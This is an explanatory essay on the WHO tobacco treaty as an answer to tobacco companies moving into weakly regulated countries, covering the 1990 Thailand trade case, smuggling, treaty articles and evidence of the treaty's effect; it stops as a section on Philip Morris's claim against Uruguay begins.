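# The WHO tobacco treaty as an answer to industry relocation, and whether a similar treaty could work for frontier AI

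## How tobacco companies moved abroad and why governments wrote a treaty

The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (the WHO tobacco treaty, or the Convention) is an international agreement that binds governments to reduce tobacco use and exposure to tobacco smoke. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted it on 21 May 2003. It is the first treaty that countries negotiated under WHO's auspices, and most have since joined. WHO calls the treaty a response to the globalisation of the tobacco epidemic, which it attributes partly to trade liberalisation, foreign investment, cross-border advertising and illicit trade in cigarettes.

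A government acting alone can reduce smoking among its own citizens by taxing cigarettes, restricting their advertising and banning smoking in workplaces. Tobacco companies can then put more effort into countries with weaker rules. Relocation here means moving a harmful activity, or the effort to promote it, from a place with strict rules to one with weaker rules. Governments that want to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face a similar worry, so the tobacco treaty's record is relevant to them too.

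### Why cigarette makers looked abroad

Researchers in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer around 1950, and by the 1970s health authorities in rich countries were campaigning against it. For a long time they saw it as a rich-country problem. Reubi and Berridge (2016), in *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, recount that when WHO took up smoking in the 1970s, some delegates from developing countries objected that it had more important things to do, such as eradicating malaria. Two works by development experts changed this view at the end of the decade. Mike Muller's *Tobacco and the Third World* and Bo Wickström's study of cigarette marketing both described Western companies building new markets in poor countries. The health experts who took up their work explained that the industry wanted these markets because consumption in the West was falling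 under increasingly strict policies.

Transnational tobacco companies, such as Philip Morris and British American Tobacco, are privately owned cigarette makers that sell in many countries. *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, by Taylor and Bettcher, two advocates of the treaty, traces their expansion by decade. The companies moved into Latin America in the 1960s and the fast-growing economies of Asia (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand) in the 1980s. In the 1990s they expanded into Africa, China and eastern Europe, where state monopolies were losing their protection after the fall of communism. They exported to some markets, and in others they licensed their brands to state monopolies or formed joint ventures with them. By 2000, about 800 million of the world's 1.25 billion smokers lived in developing countries.

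WHO officials told a trade panel in 1990 that foreign cigarettes would do more damage than local ones, though both kill. State monopolies had no competitors, so they did little to promote smoking, and their cigarettes used harsh local leaf. The American blends were smoother, had large marketing budgets, and included brands designed for women. The officials expected them to attract people who would otherwise not have smoked, especially women and adolescents.

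### Thailand's market, 1989–1990

A dispute over Thailand, where the government monopoly had sold nearly all legal cigarettes since 1939, prompted that testimony. In 1989 the American companies' export association complained to the US Trade Representative, the office that handles trade disputes for Washington. Section 301 of the US Trade Act allowed Washington to retaliate against countries whose trade practices it judged unfair, and Thailand faced penalties on exports worth US$166 million. According to Thailand, the Americans sought market entry, a zero import duty, a low excise tax and the right to advertise, which Thai law denied to the domestic producer. The United States replied that it wanted only equal treatment.

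The United States then took the case to a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization. Thailand defended its import ban under GATT's exception for measures "necessary" to protect human health. The panel accepted that smoking was a serious risk, but under the test in its report, GATT's *Thailand* (1990), a measure that broke the trade rules was "necessary" only if no reasonable alternative broke them less. The panel ruled that keeping out foreign cigarettes while allowing the sale of Thai ones was not necessary, because Thailand had other options. Thailand could ban all cigarette advertising, require companies to disclose ingredients, raise taxes, or use its monopoly to limit total supply, provided it treated foreign and Thai brands alike.

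The ruling was therefore less of a defeat for health policy than it first looked. The panel took care to protect advertising bans, saying that a ban would count as necessary even if it favoured the established Thai brand over newcomers. The letters that settled the dispute that November, published as the United States Trade Representative's *Thailand Cigarettes Agreement* (1990), gave foreign makers the right to import, distribute and price their cigarettes freely, but left their advertising subject to Thai law.

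Thai campaigners made full use of the room this left. Charoenca, Mock and colleagues (2012), in *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand*, describe how public resentment of the American pressure helped pass two strict tobacco laws in 1992, followed by a tax increase in 1993. By 2006 Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco together held about 23% of the market. Yet smoking among men fell from 59.3% in 1991 to 45.6% in 2009. Among women it stayed at around 3%, though it rose among younger women.

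*Trade and investment liberalization and Asia's noncommunicable disease epidemic* reports that smoking among adolescent boys in South Korea rose from 18.4% to 29.8% around the time the market opened. The United States had told the GATT panel that after three other Asian markets opened, total consumption fell in one, grew more slowly in another and stayed level in the third. Both sets of figures can be right, because teenagers make up a small part of total sales, though they are also the customers who will still be smoking in forty years. Taylor and Bettcher cite a broader statistical study in which lower trade barriers raised cigarette consumption substantially in low-income countries and slightly in middle-income ones. On that evidence, opening a market tends to increase smoking where the government does little to discourage it, and Thailand was an exception because its government did a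 great deal.

### Four routes of relocation

Thailand is mostly an example of the simplest route, selling and marketing cigarettes in a new country. The company must be legally allowed to import cigarettes or invest there, and after that the host government can tax and regulate it like any other seller. Whether harm follows depends largely on what that government does.

Tobacco advertising can cross borders even when the company does not relocate. A country may ban tobacco commercials on its own television channels and still receive them by satellite, online, or through sponsorship of a motor race held on another continent. The cigarettes may be legal and locally made, but the promotion comes from abroad, and the country where people watch it has no authority over the broadcaster.

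Smuggled cigarettes cross borders untaxed. Taylor and Bettcher estimate the traffic at 355 billion cigarettes a year, about a third of all cigarettes exported. Smuggling can undo a high-tax policy by supplying cheap packs to the smokers the tax is meant to discourage. It can also open a closed market. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes British American Tobacco engaging in illicit trade into Vietnam, largely through Cambodia, while it negotiated a joint venture with the Vietnamese state company. The contraband built demand for its brands and gave it leverage in the talks. In Thailand before 1990, foreign brands that were not legally on sale appeared on billboards and television. Thai officials took this as a sign that manufacturers consented to the smuggling. The United States disagreed and suggested that some cases might be trademark abuse.

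Companies can also shift their lobbying, without moving any cigarettes, to governments less able to withstand it, in order to stop or weaken rules before they take effect. Charoenca and colleagues cite an analysis which found that researchers had studied the industry's conduct in fewer than a tenth of low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold). They also quote an internal industry document according to which only a handful of activists and the foreign manufacturers understood tobacco politics in Bangkok, and "No one else knows, understands or cares." Companies that faced well-informed regulators at home had good reason to value such places.

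### The leakage rate

The leakage rate measures how far relocation defeats a rule. It is the harm the rule causes elsewhere divided by the harm it prevents where it applies. Suppose a country's new law cuts cigarette sales by 100 units at home and causes 30 additional units of sales abroad. Leakage is 30/100, or 30%, and total sales fall by 70 units. At 100% leakage the rule only moves the harm, and above 100% it increases total harm.

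Leakage includes only the foreign sales that a law causes, and causation is hard to establish. If 20 of those 30 units would have been sold abroad anyway, because incomes there were rising or a trade deal had cut tariffs, only the other 10 count and leakage is 10%. This problem comes up often with tobacco. WHO's figures to the GATT panel had smoking falling by 1.1% a year in industrialised countries and rising by 2.1% in developing ones. That pattern is consistent with large-scale relocation, but a company with healthy sales in Ohio would still have wanted customers in Bangkok. Falling Western sales gave the industry a stronger motive to expand abroad, and the trade agreements of the period, including the Uruguay Round that ended in 1994, gave it access. We know from the historical record that the companies expanded, but we can't use it to calculate a leakage rate for any particular Western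 law.

A tobacco company can gain market share without increasing harm. When a Thai smoker switches from the monopoly's brand to Marlboro, Philip Morris gains a customer, but the number of smokers stays the same. Harm increases only if more people start smoking, smokers smoke more, or fewer people quit.

### Why a treaty, and why this kind

WHO had the constitutional power to propose treaties but had never used it. Governments regarded most public health as a domestic matter, and smoking in particular looked like a private choice. Advocates of a treaty therefore had to show that tobacco was an international problem as well as a very large one. Taylor and Bettcher drew on the economic concept of a public good, something that markets fail to supply and governments must. They argued that tobacco control had become a global public good because smuggling, satellite advertising and trade rules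 could overwhelm even the best national policy.

This argument has a gap. Controlling smuggling and broadcast advertising requires cooperation between states, but a tobacco tax or a smoke-free restaurant law works at home whatever neighbouring countries do. When a WHO working group met in October 1999 to sketch the treaty's contents, it agreed to concentrate on domestic measures (taxes, warnings, advertising limits, clean indoor air and help with quitting) because the evidence for them was strongest. The only important supply-side measure was action against smuggling. Most of the proposed contents were therefore national health policy, even though the justification for a treaty was a cross-border problem. A defender can reply that common domestic rules also address relocation, since they leave companies fewer weakly regulated countries to move to, but this depends on countries implementing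 the rules.

The treaty took its form, the framework convention, from environmental law. A framework convention records what countries agree about the facts, sets general duties and creates institutions, usually including a regular meeting of the members. It leaves the details to later guidelines and to protocols, which are further treaties with more specific commitments. The main model was the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained only general obligations, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later. World consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals responsible for ozone loss, fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 in 1996. This approach lets reluctant states join early and accept stricter terms as the science or the politics shifts, though the stricter terms may never be agreed.

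### The negotiations

In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to study whether an international instrument on tobacco was feasible. The project sped up only when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a physician and former prime minister of Norway, became WHO's director-general in 1998 and made tobacco one of her priorities. In May 1999 the Assembly agreed by consensus to prepare for negotiations. A record 50 countries spoke to pledge support, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and several large tobacco growers. A working group met twice, and formal negotiations began in October 2000 with a deadline of May 2003.

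Governments that supported a treaty in principle disagreed about what it should contain. African and South-East Asian states pressed as blocs for strong terms, including a complete ban on advertising. Canada was an early backer. Thailand, which had recently lost a trade case, joined the advocates, as did Brazil, despite being a major tobacco exporter. *Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* attributes Brazil's firm position to a commission of nine ministries, including agriculture and trade, which settled the government's line at home so that its diplomats could argue for health in Geneva. *State Support* adds that Brazil and Thailand also acted out of self-interest, since both saw the treaty as a chance to lead other countries and secure their own domestic gains. Campaign groups organised as the Framework Convention Alliance, published a newsletter during the sessions and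 publicly shamed delegations that tried to weaken the text.

The United States, Germany and Japan were the most prominent of those delegations. The Americans and Germans argued that their constitutions ruled out a total advertising ban, and the final text allows for such limits. Japan's government owned most of Japan Tobacco at the time. The United States was still asking for the right to opt out of individual clauses in the spring of 2003, but it dropped the demand and joined the consensus in May.

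The treaty entered into force on 27 February 2005, after 40 states had ratified it. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* counts 168 signatories, including the European Community. A signature is only a promise to work towards joining. A Party is a state, or the European Union, that has formally accepted the treaty and is bound by it. *The global response to the global tobacco epidemic*, a chapter by Flintoff, Kapa and colleagues (2019, since updated), counts 183 Parties as of October 2024. Six countries, including the United States, had signed without ratifying.

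## What the treaty requires and how each duty bears on relocation

A state that joins the treaty accepts 38 articles, and how much each one demands depends largely on its verb. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 2 June 2004* (2004), the European Community's decision to join, attaches the full text. "Shall" creates a legal duty, while "should" only makes a recommendation. A Party that "shall endeavour" to do something has to try but need not succeed, and one that "shall consider" a step has met its duty once it has thought about it. Many articles also contain qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "in accordance with national law", which let a government decide how far to go.

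### Taxes, smoke-free places, warnings and advertising

Most of the treaty's duties concern smoking within each member country, and they affect relocation only by raising the minimum standard of regulation in the countries a company might move to.

The common minimum is weakest on tax. In Article 6 the Parties "recognise" that taxes and prices are an effective way to reduce consumption, especially among the young. Each Party "should" take account of its health objectives and adopt measures, "as appropriate", which "may include" tax policies and limits on duty-free sales. The same article preserves every government's sovereign right to set its own taxes. The only firm duty is to report tax rates and consumption trends. A Party can therefore keep its tobacco taxes low without clearly breaching the treaty. Low taxes make it easier for local people to start smoking and give smugglers a cheap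 supply to sell in high-tax countries.

Article 8, on smoke-free places, imposes a firmer duty. Each Party "shall adopt and implement" effective measures to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places. However, the article sets no deadline and does not specify whether a ventilated smoking room counts as protection.

Under Article 11, pack warnings "should" cover at least half of the main display areas and "shall" cover no less than 30% of them, so the larger size is recommended and the smaller one is mandatory. Warnings must also rotate, be legible and appear in the country's main language, while pictures are optional. Parties have three years from joining to meet these requirements and to stop packaging that creates a false impression of safety, which may include terms such as "light" and "mild". A customs officer or a journalist can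 check the 30% minimum with a ruler, but most of the treaty's requirements are harder to check.

Article 16 requires Parties to ban sales to minors, though each country may set the age. Parties need only "endeavour" to ban single cigarettes and small packs, which children can afford more easily.

The strongest of these duties concerns advertising. Under Article 13, each Party "shall" undertake a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of joining, "in accordance with its constitution or constitutional principles". Each Party decides for itself whether its constitution allows a comprehensive ban. If it does not, the Party must restrict advertising instead. At a minimum, it must prohibit misleading advertising, require health warnings on the rest, and restrict advertising on radio, on television and in print.

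Negotiators made this article stronger than either of the advertising options they started with. Before the talks, a WHO working group had drafted a list of possible clauses, dated July 2000 and later reproduced in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's papers. Under one option, governments would prohibit advertising aimed at children and regulate the rest. Under the other, they would impose "appropriate restrictions" with children mainly in mind.

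### Advertising that crosses a border

For satellite commercials and similar advertising, Article 13 puts the useful duty on the country where the broadcast starts. A Party's comprehensive ban "shall include" cross-border advertising, promotion and sponsorship originating from its territory. This is the treaty's most direct answer to relocation, because it makes a government responsible for what its own companies do to people in other countries. The duty is "subject to the legal environment and technical means available to that Party", which helps countries that cannot control their internet traffic, but also countries that do not want to.

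Parties must also ban tobacco sponsorship of international events, or restrict it if their constitutions don't allow a ban. The article confirms that a country that bans tobacco advertising may also ban such advertising from abroad and impose the same penalties. That right is of limited use against a foreign broadcaster with no staff or property in the country.

Finally, Parties "shall consider" drafting a separate protocol on cross-border advertising. In his report to the World Health Assembly (2003), Luiz Felipe de Seixas Corrêa, the Brazilian ambassador who chaired the negotiations, named cross-border advertising and illicit trade as the first two subjects for protocols. Most delegations wanted to wait until the main treaty was in force, partly because they feared that more negotiations would distract governments from ratifying it. The Parties later negotiated a protocol on illicit trade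 but have settled for guidelines on cross-border advertising.

### Smuggling

Article 15 contains some of the most specific duties in the treaty. Each Party must ensure that every cigarette pack carries a mark showing its origin. Packs sold domestically must also carry the words "Sales only allowed in" followed by the country's name, or an equivalent mark. Parties must collect data on cross-border trade, strengthen their laws against smuggling and ensure that counterfeit and contraband cigarettes are destroyed. They must also monitor untaxed cigarettes in storage or transit, since a consignment that disappears at that stage reaches the black market without tax being paid.

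These marks would have been useful in a case like Vietnam's in the 1990s, when British American Tobacco's brands entered largely through Cambodia. A Vietnamese inspector who found packs marked for sale in Cambodia would have known at once that someone had diverted them, but not who. Identifying that person requires a tracking system that records each change of hands, and the treaty requires parties only to "consider, as appropriate," developing one. Parties must also "endeavour" to license manufacturers and distributors, but they are not required to do so.

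### Liability

If a company had to pay for the illness its cigarettes caused wherever it sold them, moving to a country with weak rules would save it much less money. Article 19 does little to make companies pay. Parties "shall consider" passing laws, or promoting their existing ones, to deal with criminal and civil liability, including compensation "where appropriate". They shall also help one another in legal proceedings, "as appropriate and mutually agreed" and within the limits of national law. The article preserves any existing access to foreign courts but does not give a Thai smoker, for example, a new right to sue an American manufacturer in an American court.

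### Information, help and money

Article 5.3 requires Parties to protect tobacco policy from the industry's commercial interests, and the articles on information are meant to give officials the knowledge they need to do this. Under Article 20, Parties "shall" promote research and exchange publicly available information, including information on the industry's practices. They "shall endeavour" to build national systems for tracking tobacco use and to help maintain a global system for information on the industry's activities. In principle, a health ministry could use the global system to learn of a company's tactics in a neighbouring country that it would otherwise never hear about.

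Under Article 22, Parties also "shall cooperate" to strengthen one another's capacity, with transfers of expertise and technology "as mutually agreed". This cooperation can include drafting laws, training staff and helping farmers switch to other crops.

Under Article 26, each Party "shall provide financial support" for its own national activities, in line with its own plans and priorities. For poorer countries, Parties "shall promote, as appropriate," the use of existing aid channels, and those with seats in development banks and similar bodies "shall encourage" these bodies to help. But no rich Party has to give a poor one any particular sum, so poor countries, which take on much the same duties as rich ones, have to rely largely on their own budgets and voluntary aid to carry them out.

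### How the rules develop and how Parties account for themselves

The treaty's governing body is the Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting at which the Parties take decisions. Under Article 7 it "shall propose" guidelines for carrying out the main domestic duties. These guidelines fill in what the articles leave vague, such as what counts as protection from smoke. WHO's 2011 edition covered Article 5.3, smoke-free places, product contents, packaging, education, advertising and help with quitting, but not yet taxation. The guidelines do not bind Parties as the treaty does, but the international lawyer Gian Luca Burci, in *Global health disruptors* (2018), notes that they influenced trade and investment cases in which companies and governments challenged national tobacco laws and lost.

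The COP can adopt a protocol by a three-quarters majority if it cannot reach consensus, but the protocol binds only the Parties that choose to join it. Amendments also bind only the Parties that accept them. The countries with most to gain from attracting tobacco business can therefore decline stricter rules. After two years of membership, a Party can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

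Article 30 forbids reservations, the statements by which a state joins a treaty while exempting itself from particular clauses. The working group of 2000 had favoured allowing them because it thought governments would otherwise be unlikely to ratify. The ban prevents a country from joining for the prestige while opting out of the advertising article. But negotiators who knew they could not opt out later had good reason to soften the wording first, and the qualifiers in the text give states some of the leeway that reservations would have given them. The European Community also filed a declaration that member states with constitutional obstacles might use the exception in Article 13, which was not a reservation because the treaty already contained that exception.

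Article 2.1 encourages Parties to go further than the treaty requires, and says the treaty does not prevent stricter rules that accord with international law. An expert group appointed by the COP described 16 such measures in *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025), published by WHO FCTC (the treaty's official abbreviation). One is a permanent ban on selling tobacco to anyone born after a set date, which the Maldives brought into force in November 2025. *FCTC COP11*, by ASH, a campaign group that supported the decision, reports that COP11 adopted a decision on these measures in Geneva that month. WHO FCTC's draft of the decision "invites" action rather than requiring it.

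Letting countries pass stricter laws than the treaty requires can encourage relocation, because each country that does so widens the gap between itself and countries that stop at the minimum. The experts saw this risk in one of their own proposals, which would make tobacco companies pay for the waste they cause, and warned that companies might respond by moving operations to regions with weaker rules. Forbidding stricter laws would be worse, though, because it would hold the most ambitious governments back to the level of the rest.

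Parties "shall submit" periodic reports to the COP, the first within two years of joining. The reports describe their laws, the obstacles they have met and the help they have given or received. The treaty's secretariat passes the reports on, but the text gives it no power to check them. If two Parties disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 27 directs them to negotiate or to use another peaceful method of their choice, such as mediation. If that fails, they must keep trying. A state can declare in advance that it accepts compulsory arbitration, but it does not have to. Only Parties can use these procedures, so a health charity or a smoker cannot bring a dispute under them.

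### What negotiators left out

The July 2000 menu contained only proposals, which delegations could accept or leave out of the treaty. They left out several clauses that would have made relocation harder.

| Subject | Working group's menu, July 2000 | Treaty, May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco tax | Excise of at least two-thirds of the pack price, with coordinated minimum rates | Each Party "should" take account of its health objectives |
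| Duty-free sales | Prohibition | Measures "may include" prohibition or restriction |
| Support for tobacco growing | Gradual end to subsidies and government support | Parties "shall promote, as appropriate," alternatives for growers |
| Exporting countries | "Special responsibility" to give developing countries technical support | No equivalent |
| Liability | Procedures for compensation, or a protocol on the subject | Parties "shall consider" legislation |
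| Compliance | A standing body to review implementation | Review by the COP, which may set up further bodies |
| Money | A mechanism for grants and concessional finance | Existing channels, with a voluntary fund as a possibility |

In the working group's comments, some delegations found the tax clause too prescriptive, and others thought tax had no place in the treaty. Another objection was that a ban on subsidies might conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and that some countries would have difficulty ratifying it. Several governments wanted to leave liability to national law. These objections reflected a general concern that too many specific obligations would deter countries from joining, and a majority favoured a "strong but general convention" that as many as possible could accept.

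There is a reasonable case for that choice, because a demanding treaty with 40 members would have left tobacco companies many non-member countries to move to. But a country that joins because the terms are easy may remain just as attractive to them as before. Campaigners thought negotiators had given up too much. When the chair issued a new draft in July 2002, Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Draft Text for International Tobacco Treaty is Disappointingly Weak* (2002) blamed the draft's weakness on the approach of "a small minority of countries, including the United States".

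The treaty also does not cap how many cigarettes a country may produce or export, and the working group's menu never included a proposal to do so. The lack of a cap is a large difference from the ozone agreements that served as the model, which came to limit the harmful chemicals themselves. The experts' 16 optional measures now include a quota on tobacco manufacture and imports that shrinks every year, but the experts acknowledge that no country has yet provided real-world evidence of its effect.

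Trade law caused a more open fight. After the Thai case, many campaigners wanted a clause giving health priority over trade rules. *International trade versus public health during the FCTC negotiations, 1999–2003* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2011) uses interviews with participants, negotiating records and tobacco industry documents to explain why the treaty has no such clause. The industry opposed it. So did some governments that otherwise wanted a strong treaty, because they feared disguised protectionism and a precedent for escaping obligations under earlier treaties. Negotiators compromised by leaving the relationship with trade law out of the treaty. Some health advocates accepted this because they believed health would win future disputes anyway. Hammond had led the campaigners' lobbying committee and took part in these discussions, so the study is partly an insider's account.

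That leaves a line in the preamble, where the Parties declare themselves "determined to give priority to their right to protect public health". A preamble can help a court interpret the articles, but it does not override another treaty. A Party that adopts stricter rules under Article 2.1 must still comply with trade law, much as Thailand did in 1990.

The treaty provides no sanctions for Parties that violate it and no inspections to detect violations. The 2000 menu had neither, but it proposed a review body that would have had a standing duty to examine compliance and could have asked a Party for further information. Some delegations thought the body unnecessary, and the final text gives the COP only a general power to create the bodies it needs.

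Finally, no article requires a company's home state to control what the company does abroad, apart from the rule on advertising sent from its territory. In 2000, some delegations wanted to hold developed countries accountable for the tobacco they exported to developing ones, and one view was that liability rules should cover actions in one country that damaged health in another. The working group's list of options also included a principle that the industry should be responsible for harm caused by its products "worldwide". The adopted text instead makes liability a matter "determined by each Party within its jurisdiction". A company's legal exposure therefore depends largely on the countries where it sells, including those it chose because their laws were weak.

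### One company and three versions of country B

A hypothetical cigarette maker has its head office and a factory in country A, which is a Party to the treaty. Country A raises its tobacco tax and bans advertising, and the company's sales there fall. Its managers look at country B, where incomes are rising and few women smoke.

Tobacco companies might have moved into country B anyway, but country A's rules give them more reason to. A's advertising ban frees money that a company used to spend on marketing at home, and falling revenue may push managers into a market they had thought too difficult. An advertising ban in B would stop both the campaigns that were coming anyway and those that A displaced.

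Suppose first that B is a Party that does everything the treaty requires. The company can still import cigarettes or build a factory there. It cannot advertise them, its packs must carry warnings over at least 30% of the main display areas, and B must protect people from smoke in offices and on buses. But the company can compete on price, because B has no firm duty to raise its taxes. If a pack costs the equivalent of $10 in A and $3 in B, a smuggler who takes it from B to A has up to $7 to cover costs and profit. The markings B requires on packs will help A's customs officers see where they came from. If B joined only last year, though, it has four more years to ban advertising, and a company that moves quickly can make its brand familiar in that time while B remains in full compliance.

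Now suppose B has ratified the treaty and done almost nothing since. Its legal duties are the same, but the company can put up billboards and sponsor concerts. Officials in A can raise the matter at the COP or open talks under Article 27. They cannot send inspectors or impose a penalty under the treaty, and they can force arbitration only if B has agreed to it. Whether help would work depends on why B has failed to act. If its health ministry has two employees and no lawyer, help with drafting under Article 22 could change the company's prospects within a few years. If ministers prefer the investment, offers of help will achieve little. Campaigners in B can still point to their government's written promise, and in some countries they can take the government to court over it.

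In the last version, B never joined the treaty, so it has no treaty duty to ban tobacco advertising or submit reports. The treaty does not restrict A's trade with B, so the factory in A can supply B without limit. A's tax increase will not affect those exports if, as is usual, A taxes only cigarettes sold at home. A must still stop the company from broadcasting commercials from A into B, since that duty applies whether or not the receiving country is a Party. The company can avoid this restriction by hiring an advertising agency in B. If B has passed strict tobacco laws of its own and enforces them, the managers will find it less attractive than a Party that has not carried out its treaty commitments.

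## The case that a common minimum standard works

A cigarette company has little to gain from moving into a new country if it will face the same advertising ban and health warnings there. WHO, many tobacco control researchers and the treaty's secretariat argue that the treaty has brought most of the world closer to having such common rules. The treaty has no penalties, so their argument relies on almost every government adopting the same well-tested measures, which leaves few lenient countries for a company under pressure elsewhere.

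Supporters of the treaty also argue that small states gain the most. A health ministry with a few staff and no lawyer can copy wording that other governments have already negotiated, and can cite the research behind it instead of commissioning its own. If a company threatens to sue, or the finance minister objects, the health minister can reply that the country has a treaty obligation. *WHO's first global health treaty* (Nikogosian and da Costa e Silva, 2015), written by two officials who led the treaty's secretariat, stresses that governments negotiated the guidelines as well as the treaty, so a ministry that follows them can point to international agreement.

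### How far the laws have spread

WHO tracks tobacco laws through MPOWER, a package of six measures: monitoring tobacco use, smoke-free places, help with quitting, warnings, advertising bans and taxes. It defines a best-practice level for each measure. *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), from WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), reports that WHO's 2025 count found 155 countries with at least one measure at that level. These countries are home to 6.1 billion people, three-quarters of the world's population. In 2007, 44 countries with 1.2 billion people had reached that level for at least one measure, according to Global Issues' *Global Tobacco Control Efforts Protect up to 6.1 Billion People* (2025).

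The headline figure is generous, because WHO counts a country's whole population as protected if the country has just one measure. Only Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Türkiye have all six, and 40 countries have none. The measures have also spread unevenly. Picture warnings went from 9 countries in 2007 to 110, with 62% of the world's people. Comprehensive smoke-free laws cover 79 countries, with a third of the world's people. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) classes 53 of those countries as low- or middle-income. Best-practice advertising bans cover only 68 countries, with a little over a quarter of the world's people. On tax, three countries have reached the best-practice level since 2022, while 134 have failed to make cigarettes less affordable. Advertising and price matter a great deal to a company building a new market, and the common standard has spread least in these areas.

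For relocation, the gap between strict and lenient countries matters more than the average. In *Tobacco Control Progress in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2016), Anderson, Becher and Winkler scored each country's laws as a percentage of what WHO recommends. The world average rose from 47% in 2007 to 61% in 2014. Upper-middle-income countries went from 46% to 66% and high-income countries from about 62% to 70%, so the gap shrank from roughly 16 points to 4, as the treaty's supporters would hope. The least developed countries also improved, but only to 45%, and their gap with high-income countries barely narrowed, from about 28 points to 25. The scores also measure laws on paper, and Anderson, Becher and Winkler warn that they overstate how strong tobacco control is in practice.

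### Whether joining the treaty made the difference

Nikogosian and da Costa e Silva report that 135 of the 168 Parties that had submitted reports, or 80%, adopted or strengthened tobacco laws after ratifying. That figure doesn't show how many would have done so anyway. It also relies on governments' self-reports, which can overstate progress. In their 2018 reports, Parties put their implementation of the tax article at 64%, but WHO's independently checked data for the same year showed that only 20% of countries taxed cigarettes at 75% or more of the retail price. The gap is large, though part of it is a matter of definition, since the treaty sets no tax rate.

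Better evidence comes from comparing countries. Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz (2016) compared the adoption of smoke-free laws for workplaces, restaurants and bars in countries that had and had not ratified the treaty, allowing for income and years since ratification. Ratifying made a country significantly more likely to pass such a law, but the effect faded, with a half-life of 3.1 years for workplaces and 3.8 years for restaurants and bars. After about six years, only a quarter of the original boost to workplace laws remained, so the treaty did little to prompt governments that had not acted soon after joining.

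*Effect of the framework convention on tobacco control* (Sanders-Jackson, Song and colleagues, 2013) tracked warning labels from 1965 to 2012. Countries made 8.4 changes a year to their labelling rules between 1984 and 2003, and 22.3 a year between 2003 and 2012. The rate had been rising since the 1960s, so the treaty can't explain all of the increase. The study therefore used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a country is to act in a given year if it has not acted yet. Among countries that already had a compulsory warning, the treaty raised the rate of adopting a compliant one by an estimated 27% a year. Where companies had instead put voluntary warnings on their packs, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The study concludes that voluntary labels slowed the adoption of compulsory ones, which would have made them an easy way for companies to keep a market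 lightly regulated.

The main objection to all such findings is that governments already inclined to control tobacco may have both joined the treaty and passed laws sooner. Ratification would then reflect their intentions rather than cause their laws. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures Specified in Framework Convention*, addressed this objection most directly. To establish what each country's laws had been before the negotiations, they used a 1997 catalogue of smoking and advertising rules around the world, which a trade body had compiled and which they found in the tobacco industry's files. They then tested whether the years since ratification predicted a country's laws in 2018–19, controlling for its earlier laws, its income and the strength of its government.

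| Measure | Countries with it in the late 1990s | Countries with it in 2018–19 | Change in odds for each year since ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture warnings on at least half the pack | 0% | 58% | +17% |
| Smoking ban in pubs | 0% | 40% | +13% |
| Smoking ban in offices | 7% | 45% | +13% |
| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% | +10% (not statistically significant) |
| Ban on advertising in shops | 12% | 51% | +8% (not statistically significant) |
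| Tax of at least 75% of the price | 13% | 20% | −11% (not statistically significant) |

The yearly changes add up, so if a country had a 20% chance of banning smoking in pubs when it joined, ten more years of membership would raise that chance to about 46%. Except on tax, a country's laws in the 1990s did not predict its later ones, which counts against the idea that the same keen governments were always ahead.

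The study doesn't settle the matter, though, because laws passed by 1997 are a poor guide to what a government wanted in 2005. Uruguay, for example, ratified the treaty in July 2004. The following March, Tabaré Vázquez, a cancer doctor, became president and began issuing a series of strict tobacco decrees. The study's controls would not account for his election. The comparison group is also small. Only 15 of the 193 countries in the data had not joined the treaty by the end of 2019, so the study mostly compares early joiners with late ones.

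The tax result may be the best evidence that the treaty itself had an effect. A government that simply disliked smoking would probably raise taxes, since that works well and brings in money. But laws changed most where the treaty or its guidelines were specific, for example about the size of warnings, and least on tax, where the text was vague. Hiilamo and Glantz suggest this explanation, but they also suggest another, that finance ministries control taxes and often have closer ties to the industry than health ministries do. A country with a keen health minister and an unwilling finance minister would show the same pattern with or without a treaty.

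The treaty's effect is harder to separate from the effect of money. Michael Bloomberg's foundation began supporting tobacco control around the world in 2007, and it and the Gates Foundation funded the MPOWER programme, which WHO introduced in 2008. *Smokefree Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* describes how the industry and its allies blocked effective smoke-free laws there through the 1980s and 1990s. It credits the later progress to the treaty together with professional campaign groups, links between researchers and governments, technical help from international bodies and foreign funding. Crosbie, Edison and colleagues (2024), in *Adopting a WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control-Based Tobacco Control Law*, likewise found that local and international campaigners helped bring about Ethiopia's law, which follows the treaty's text. Supporters can fairly say that the treaty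 gave all these people a shared list of demands, but governments might not have acted on it without the money and the campaigners.

The treaty's support programme for poorer members, FCTC 2030, gives them an estimate of what tobacco costs their economy and what stronger laws would save. Tauras (2024), in *Tobacco control in low-income and middle-income countries*, reports that 16 of 21 countries advanced tobacco control during or after this exercise. However, these countries had applied for the help, so they were probably more willing than most to act.

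This research shows that fewer countries remained lenient, which is the first step in the supporters' argument, but none of it shows that companies gave up on moving. Studies disagree about whether people smoked less as a result. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) credits ratification with reductions, while *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* found no faster fall in global cigarette consumption.

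### Philip Morris against Uruguay

Supporters often point to the treaty's use in court. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to an international tribunal and claim compensation for laws that reduce the value of its business. Philip Morris brought such a claim against Uruguay, a country of 3.4 million people, in February 2010.

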